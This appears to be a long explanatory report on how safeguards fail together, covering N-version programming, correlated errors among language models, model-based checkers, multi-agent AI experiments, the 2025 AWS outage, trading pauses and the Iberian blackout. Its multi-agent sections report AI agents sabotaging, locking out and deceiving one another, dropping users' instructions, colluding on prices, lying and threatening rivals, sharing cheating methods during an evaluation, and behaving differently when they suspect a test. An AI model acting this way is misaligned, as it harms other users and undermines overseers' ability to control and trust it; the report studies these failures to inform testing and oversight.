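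Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any part, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 arises in a crisis. Each safeguard misses half of those cases but only 1 in 2,000 of the others, so it still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses are otherwise unrelated, both safeguards miss about 1 case in 4,000 overall and 1 in 4 during a crisis. An approver who measured β in quiet conditions would not have detected this higher rate of joint failure.

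### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so in N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions and the system takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, but they did so on 1,255.

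In the published counts, one version failed on about 700 tests on average. Two versions picked at random failed together on about 13, compared with the 0.4 expected if failures were independent. Adding a second version therefore helped far less than the theory predicted, but a pair still failed together about 54 times less often than one version failed alone. Some pairs were much worse. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too.

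Separating the students did not prevent shared mistakes, because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, with at most 1,004 lines each.

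Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using different models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 versions that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions used the circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form a long, flat triangle.

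Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one version to 131 for a vote of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but left the shared ones, much as the beta-factor model predicts.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given, and below 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

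### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them.

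Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers, but it still makes a vote among models less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models with the right answer were often outnumbered.

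Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a standard statistical formula. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

> Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

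The best single judge did at least as well as Kohli's panel. But the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) beat every individual judge at checking product descriptions. It used 21 judge configurations, worth about 2.6 effective votes. Voting probably helps most when the judges are about equally good, because otherwise the weaker ones can outvote the best.

Forecasts may be even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by Kohli's formula. Someone who consults all three in a crisis could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

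### Using one model to check another

The important figure for a checker is how often it misses the errors that the first system actually makes. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 task out of 1,000. A checker that catches 999 of every 1,000 errors in a general test may catch only 900 of every 1,000 errors this agent makes. In that case, 1 task in 10,000 would still end in harm.

Models are particularly bad at catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 models and found that checking by a model from a different family improved results more than checking by the same model or a closely related one. The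 benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more similar.

A model from a different developer is not necessarily a better reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors, all written by one of Anthropic's models. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by the original model in a fresh session, and a lightweight Google model was no better. One review by GPT-5.4 and one by the original model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than its difference from the original.

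Changing what the checker knows can also help. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker built on the same model can still find errors if it has a narrower task, compares several attempts, or checks a particular claim against a source. But a checker from another company will miss an error in a data feed if it relies on the same feed. For some harms, the best second safeguard may be an ordinary program that enforces a fixed limit, because it shares neither the model nor the data.

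### AI agents that go wrong together

Anderson argues that agents sharing a model or an environment may go wrong at the same time, even if none had a harmful goal beforehand. One agent's bad idea may spread to others through messages, or many agents may read the same file or website and react in the same harmful way. He therefore recommends always monitoring agents with a different model from their own, ideally one from another family.

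Anderson's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their similar training and shared task might therefore have led them to misbehave together even without contact. The case is good evidence that agents can fail together, but it doesn't show how much they influenced one another.

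In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a software project and gave one of them instructions to spread an ideology. They refined the instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread more easily than harmful ones such as AI supremacy, which took hold in some models but not others. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

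That is encouraging for open persuasion, which a warning can describe in advance. Other influences may be harder to stop. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent could pass a bias through a network of six agents using text that seemed unrelated to it, although the bias weakened as it spread. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour while playing competitive games, and repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can keep a group in a harmful position that each member would reject alone.

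Warning agents about persuasion also doesn't address failures caused by a shared environment. If one misleading document can misdirect every agent that reads it, the agents can fail together even if they never exchange a message.

### The cloud outage of October 2025

Redundancy can itself cause a failure, as Sagan argued about nuclear weapons. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to DynamoDB, a database service. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB and failed too.

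Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System, a directory that turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and apply the plans, so that updates continue if one location fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

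1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor quickly applied one and began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service.

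The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand about two and a half hours later, but related problems continued into the next afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

With only one Enactor, this conflict could not have happened, but a failure of that Enactor would have stopped all updates. The beta-factor model would not have predicted the outage, because it covers safeguards that break down together, and here two working safeguards caused the failure. An STPA map would have been more useful because it would have shown that three programs could change the same record.

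Another backup failed because its designers had prepared for a different fault. The AWS support site was supposed to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the account system sent invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users.

### What diversity buys and what it costs

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one, though AI has made programs much cheaper to write. Owners still have to test and update every version.

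Diversity is most useful when disagreement between programs can trigger a response that is safe whichever program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs for some of its wing controls and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it.

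Stopping whenever the two programs disagree causes more interruptions. If each program is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and β is 0.1, both are wrong about once in 10,000, but they disagree about once in 560. A railway can tolerate a few unnecessary red signals, but an air-defence crew under attack may not be able to tolerate a system that stops this often.

Diversity across a whole combination of systems can also help. Trading agents that follow different rules are less likely to react all at once, and so are data centres with different limits for voltage dips.

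### Choosing a figure for β

Very small chances of joint failure are hard to confirm by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that two safeguards fail together no more than once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

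Testing the second safeguard on the first one's known failures takes far fewer cases. If a checker catches all of 300 genuine errors made by an agent, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the checker misses at most 1 per cent of such errors. This holds only for errors like those in the sample, so the sample should include errors made under the hardest conditions the approver expects. Without such a test, it is safer to count two safeguards as one if they share a model and its data.

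## Testing the systems in combination

Assessors can use maps, gain estimates and tests of shared failures to find many dangers, but only those they thought to look for. Running the systems together can expose others if the tests include the right conditions, though nobody can test every condition.

Suppose 20 systems work together and each has five modes, such as normal, starting up, overloaded, on backup and shut down. There are 190 ways to choose two systems and 25 ways to set their modes, which makes 4,750 pairs of modes. The same calculation gives 142,500 triples and about 95 trillion ways to set all 20 systems. At one test a second, testing all 95 trillion would take about three million years.

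### Covering pairs and triples

Testing every pair of modes takes far fewer tests than testing every combination of modes, because a single test with all 20 systems running covers 190 pairs. A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of modes, or every triple, occurs at least once. According to the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*, as few as 45 tests can cover every pair in a setup of this size.

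This small array covers every pair for three systems that each have a normal and an emergency mode:

| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| **2** | Normal | Emergency | Emergency |
| **3** | Emergency | Normal | Emergency |
| **4** | Emergency | Emergency | Normal |

The array includes four of the eight full combinations. The four it omits include the one with all three systems in emergency mode, the state a crisis is most likely to produce. A tester should therefore manually add the combinations expected in a crisis.

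The number of tests needed grows much faster with the number of modes per system than with the number of systems. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it is roughly proportional to *v*<sup>*t*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the number of systems, *v* is the number of modes per system and *t* is 2 for pairs or 3 for triples. By this formula, doubling the systems from 20 to 40 increases the number of tests by less than a quarter, while doubling the modes from five to ten quadruples the number needed for pairs.

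Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies of software failures from 1999 to 2004. Most of the failures needed only one or two conditions, progressively fewer needed three or more, and NIST has seen none that needed more than six. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a recalled medical device that failed only when its altitude setting was zero metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. In several studies, tests that covered every group of four to six conditions found all the faults that exhaustive testing found.

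This evidence is encouraging, but Kuhn has called it "certainly not conclusive". It comes from individual software products, and nobody has shown that the limit of six holds for 20 systems with different owners. Covering every group of six modes in the example would also take at least 15,625 tests, which is feasible in a simulation but not with real equipment and staff.

An array of modes also leaves out timing. A list of modes would not normally include the delay that set off the Amazon Web Services outage. A tester can add timing as another factor, with values such as "current readings" and "old readings". An array that included both timing and the number of batteries would have found the unstable case in the earlier battery example.

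### What a clean record proves

A combination that passes every test may still fail occasionally. The rule of three gives a limit on how often:

> If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

If a combination fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 per cent. So 3,000 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one failure, a tester needs about 4,700 runs in all to support the same claim. If the owner fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the repaired system makes a new combination.

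The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 runs by replaying ten recorded days of trading 300 times each. If the outcome depends mostly on the day, the tester has only about ten independent results, and the failure rate on other days could be as high as 1 in 4.

Even independent runs are evidence only about conditions like those in the test. If one run in 100 simulates a crisis, 3,000 runs include 30 crises, and even if no run fails, the systems could still fail in 1 crisis out of 10. An approver who cares about crises should ask for most of the runs to simulate them, and for the crisis results to be reported separately.

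A tester of AI agents has to check that the runs are separate rather than assume it. Anderson notes that the agents which coordinated in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were supposed to be working independently.

### Four ways to run systems together

| Method | What it can reveal | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint simulation:** the systems' software runs in a simulated environment | Feedback loops, conflicting commands and rare combinations of modes | High to build, low for each run | Anything the simulated environment leaves out |
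| **Fault injection:** testers delay messages, falsify readings or switch parts off | Bad responses to rare faults, and safeguards that fail together | Low in a simulation, high on live equipment, where it can do damage | Faults that nobody thought of |
| **Silent running:** a new system receives live data, but its output goes only into a log | Mistakes on real data, and disagreements with the staff | Little risk, but possibly months of waiting | The effects of the system's own actions, and events that don't occur during the trial |
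| **Full exercise:** the real staff use the real equipment in a staged emergency | Unclear authority, missed alarms and broken communications | The highest for each run | Rare failures, and how people act when the danger is real |

A simulation's accuracy depends on how well it describes each system. A simulation of the Virginia grid would have predicted the 2024 event only if its data centres counted voltage dips, as the real ones did. Running each owner's actual software and settings is therefore better than using a simplified version written by someone else. People are harder to simulate. Researchers have used AI models to make the decisions in simulated fund withdrawals and nuclear crises, but a model may not behave as a frightened investor or officer would.

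Fault injection works well with a simulation, because the tester can try a fault at many moments without harming anyone. Delaying one of Amazon's programs while the others continued might have exposed the conflict that caused the outage. The contracts described earlier are a good source of faults, since the tester can make each assumption in them false.

Silent running can't reveal a feedback loop that passes through the new system. If the bookseller bordeebook had run its pricing program silently, the log would have shown a price steadily 27 per cent above profnath's, because profnath's program could not have reacted to a price that bordeebook never posted. Running several new systems silently together doesn't help, because none of them is exposed to the effects of the others. A trial in which the system acts on a very small scale can reveal some of these effects, but others may appear only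 above a threshold that the trial doesn't reach.

Exercises are most useful for finding problems with people and their equipment. A staged emergency in the Zurich control room, with the main telephone lines off, could have revealed that the backup line was faulty and that one controller could not cover two workstations. But exercises are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and they can be dangerous if people or machines treat them as real events, as when exercise data set off an American missile alarm in 1979.

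A sensible order is to run the covering array in simulation, with injected faults, and then run the new system silently on live data. If those data include situations the simulation never produced, the simulation needs correcting before anyone relies on its results. Exercises are expensive, so they are best kept for the few worst cases that remain.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

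Some developers have begun to test groups of AI agents in the same ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on conflicting instructions. In each run, Anthropic told three agents, all copies of one model, to rewrite the same Python server program. It gave each agent a different target language and didn't tell it about the others. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that they shared. The agents had four hours per run, and Anthropic made 120 runs with each model.

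Each task was ordinary programming work for a single agent, but when the agents ran together they started what Anthropic calls a turf war. With every model tested, they soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic recorded whether each run ended by force, ended with all but one agent giving up, ended in a truce, or never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, often with an apology and a request for a person to decide.

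The results for Mythos 5 are much better, but they would not be good enough for a fast crisis. In some of its runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, which is acceptable for a programming project but too slow for a market that can collapse in minutes. The sample is also small for this purpose. Even if all 120 runs had ended in a truce, the rule of three would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 40.

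The agents also reached some truces without consulting their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. These truces are better than sabotage, but an approver would still want the agents to stop and ask.

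The set-up made conflict likely because the agents could not all carry out their instructions, and each had enough control over the shared machine to lock the others out. Anthropic says it based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't report how often that behaviour occurs. An STPA map could have identified the conflicting instructions before any run, but would not have shown that the agents would respond by attacking one another. The main reason to run such a test is to discover responses like this.

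### Failures without a conflict

In other experiments in the study, agents interfered with each other even though nobody had given them incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, but their combined traffic prevented nearly all of it.

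Agents can also coordinate when their owners don't want them to. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. So blocking messages between agents doesn't make them independent if they can see the results of one another's actions.

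Another experiment is closer to how a team of decision aids might work. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

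More trust between agents would help a group use a fact that only one member has, but it would also make the group easier to mislead. In a further experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Tests should cover both situations, one where a single agent has a fact the others lack and one where an agent lies, because a change that improves one result may worsen the other.

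Group size also matters. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game and measured the share of their proposed changes that became part of the shared code. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the teams grew. Newer models kept it higher, but mostly because each agent worked on its own files. Developers already use much larger groups. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that about 1,000 agents worked together to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A successful test with five agents is weak evidence of how a group of that size will behave.

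### Do organisations of agents behave worse than one agent?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team built on the same model. Both were given 12 tasks in which getting a better business result could mean acting less ethically. Ten of the tasks were to write consulting proposals, such as how to raise a bank's profits on loans, and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two were to build software, one to recommend news articles from a collection that included fake stories and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

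With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues measured ethics by how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Another AI model scored the proposals, so they also asked people to rate 74 of them without knowing the source. On a scale from 0 to 1, these people gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The gap was partly because single agents refused more tasks, but about 78 per cent of it remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals.

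The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and the agents doing those jobs tended to ignore any constraint their instructions didn't mention. Colleagues often ignored agents that raised ethical concerns and stopped including them in emails. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Sagan's warning that people check less carefully when someone else will also check seems to apply here too.

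The result doesn't hold for every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05, and in the sepsis task it almost disappeared. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because the single agents and the teams improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

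An approver therefore can't assume that a team will be worse than its members, or that a safer model will make a safer team. The difference between the news task and the other two is a good reason to test the team on the task it will do, and to repeat the test whenever the owner changes the model.

### What the developers publish

AI companies' safety reports on new models are called system cards. In August 2026, Anderson found few multi-agent tests in them, only a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. His count is slightly too low, because Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports a score of 86.57 per cent on a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

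Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of teams of five or ten copies of the model, and of a lead agent that creates its own assistants. On BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6 per cent, about three points above the best single agent, and worked almost six times as fast as a single agent with a large budget. Anthropic also measured how well teams could reconstruct computer programs. These tests cover accuracy, speed and cost, and the card's table of contents lists no safety test of interacting agents. All the agents in a team worked on the same task, so the results don't show how agents with conflicting instructions would behave.

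Vending Bench Arena is closer to a safety test because the agents' interests conflict. According to Anderson, Claude agents in the arena lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic had trained them to resist hostile agents and to do business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A change that protects an agent from other agents can therefore make it more dangerous to them, and a test of the agent alone could easily miss this.

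An approver will usually have to ask for joint safety tests or arrange them, and the results may still be a poor guide to live use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any of its other recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If agents behave differently when they suspect a test, even 3,000 clean runs may not show how they will behave in live use. Silent running offers a partial check, because the agents receive genuine data and tasks. If their logged decisions differ from their decisions on similar simulated cases, the approver should give the simulation less weight.

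## Setting limits and stops that do not defeat each other

Joint tests always leave some chance of failure in a crisis, so an approver also needs ways to contain the damage. A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of orders per minute, lets a system keep running within bounds. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops a system at once, by hand or automatically. Like other safety constraints, these can interfere with each other.

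### What a designer has to choose

| Choice | Possible answers | What can go wrong in a combination |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A price fall, a loss, a voltage | One system's stop changes the number that triggers the next |
| **Length** | Five seconds, the rest of the day, until someone intervenes | A short stop may end before anyone finds the fault, and a long one deprives other systems of something they need |
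| **Coverage** | One program, one share, a whole market | Linked systems carry on with information missing |
| **State left behind** | Orders withdrawn, customers cut off, computers on batteries | The state is safe for the owner but harms the neighbours |
| **Restart** | Automatic, by the owner, by a central operator | Everyone restarts at once, or each waits for the others |

Designers of a kill switch can easily overlook the state it leaves behind. Suppose a program buys shares in one market and then sells futures in another to cancel the risk. If the switch stops the program between the two steps, the firm is left with shares it never meant to keep, in a market that may be falling. A better switch would block new risks but still let the program, or a simpler one, complete the hedge. The switch should also work from outside the program, because a faulty program may not respond to a command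 to stop.

### Stopping too early or too late

A sensitive trigger causes needless stops, and an insensitive one lets a real fault run for longer. Suppose a trading program develops a fault once a year and then loses $0.5 million a minute. An automatic stop acts one minute after the day's loss reaches a set limit. Ordinary bad days also bring losses above $1 million 20 times a year, above $2 million five times a year, and above $5 million once in five years. The table shows the yearly cost of faults and needless stops together:

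| Loss limit | Loss from the yearly fault | Total if a needless stop costs $0.1 million | Total if a needless stop costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $21.5 million |
| **$2 million** | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | $7.5 million |
| **$5 million** | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $5.7 million |

The middle limit is best if a needless stop is cheap, and the highest limit is best if it is expensive. The owner and the approver may disagree even if both calculate correctly, because the owner may count the $0.1 million of business it loses but not the $0.9 million that the stop costs other firms. The data centres in Virginia had the same incentive, since a needless switch to batteries cost them almost nothing.

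How quickly a stop acts can matter more than where its limit is set. If the fault loses $5 million a minute, the one-minute delay alone costs $5 million. Cutting the delay to a second would save more than lowering the limit from $5 million to $1 million. A kill switch that depends on someone noticing the problem would be slower still, so it works better as a backup to an automatic stop than as a replacement.

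### The trading pauses of August 2015

On 24 August 2015, American share prices opened sharply lower after markets fell around the world. In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) describe the day as the first true opportunity to assess the safeguards introduced after the flash crash of 2010. They worked for BlackRock, which issues many of the funds that had trouble that morning.

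One of these safeguards, called limit up-limit down, keeps the price of each share or fund within a band and can pause trading when the price reaches the edge. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold other securities and themselves trade on an exchange. Trading in these products paused more than three times each on average.

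Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this safely, they need current prices for those shares and a market in which to sell them. But other safeguards against a market collapse kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from trading at the New York Stock Exchange opening. With little arbitrage to support them, many fund prices fell steeply, which triggered trading pauses in the funds too.

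The rules for restarting trading then made matters worse. A pause should give buyers and sellers time to find a new price, usually through an auction. NYSE Arca, an exchange on which many funds trade, limited how far the price could move in that auction, so a fund that had fallen too far could recover only in steps. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, SEC staff found that these auctions left many orders unmatched. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* adds that the narrow limits may have caused further halts.

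The safeguards don't explain everything that happened. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, though all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pause. The evidence that the safeguards contributed is strongest for the slow recovery, because the limits on the auctions directly prevented some of the trades that would have corrected prices.

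In January 2017, the SEC approved a new procedure for reopening after a pause (Federal Register, 2017). The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which studied how the pauses that day had affected linked options and futures, did not appear until December 2017, more than two years after they occurred. Before introducing a pause, an approver should trace such links, starting with every product whose price depends on what the pause would stop.

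### Does a threshold attract selling?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a threshold can act like a magnet. Investors who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold.

Suppose that every $10 million of sales lowers the market by 1 per cent, and that the market closes for the day if it falls 5 per cent. It has already fallen 4 per cent, and investors are about to sell another $6 million, which would take the fall to 4.6 per cent. Others plan to sell $8 million in the afternoon, when there may be more buyers. If they sell half of that now because they fear the closure, the two groups' sales total $10 million, the fall reaches 5 per cent, and the market closes. The market might not have fallen that far without the closure rule.

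China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after the turmoil of the previous August. On its first day, share prices fell far enough to trigger it and stop trading, as The Trade reported. The magnet theory would predict this, but weak manufacturing data had also given investors a reason to sell. The first day shows that a circuit breaker doesn't prevent a steep fall, but not how much of the selling came from fear of the closure.

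Better evidence would come from comparing the speed of selling just before a threshold with the speed after an equal fall in a similar market without one. This comparison is essential because the feedback loops described earlier can speed up selling even without a threshold. Researchers would also need to account for each day's news.

The magnet theory lacks firm evidence but is plausible enough to influence a design. It applies only where people or programs can foresee the stop and gain by acting first, so it matters far more for traders than for voltage relays. It would also apply to a market-wide stop on AI agents. Investors have less reason to rush to trade before a short pause than before a closure for the day. The five-second pause of 2010 was too short to trap anyone, and prices steadied after it. But a pause that short gives nobody time to investigate, so a designer may want a short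 pause after a moderate fall and a longer one only after a much deeper one.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds, cutting off more than 50 million people. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The panel, convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found a combination of causes, several of which were protective actions.

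The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which does no useful work but flows back and forth in any alternating-current system. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

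Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so their absorption fell too. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that it fell by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected, and plants supplying another 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. Each disconnection protected the disconnected equipment but left less reactive power being absorbed from the grid, so the voltage rose for the plants that remained.

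The loss of generation also lowered the frequency. At 12:33:19 this triggered load shedding, which automatically cuts off customers so that demand matches the remaining supply. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

| Protective action | Purpose | Effect on the combination |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconnecting lines and reducing exports** | Damp the oscillations | Raised the voltage |
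| **Disconnecting plants** | Protect equipment from high voltage | Raised the voltage for other plants |
| **Load shedding** | Stop the fall in frequency | Probably raised the voltage again |
| **Disconnecting the links abroad** | Protect neighbouring grids | Left Iberia isolated but helped keep the rest of Europe running |

The effect of load shedding is the least certain entry. Bialek argues that it further unloaded the lines and disconnected customers' equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which led more plants to disconnect. In its report, the Spanish government considers this possible, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. ENTSO-E is more cautious, saying that the scheme could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Iberia was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe when load shedding began,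 so the shedding may have hastened the collapse but is unlikely to have caused it.

### Whose settings were wrong?

Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected at voltages below the required threshold and others disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, recommended reviewing these settings.

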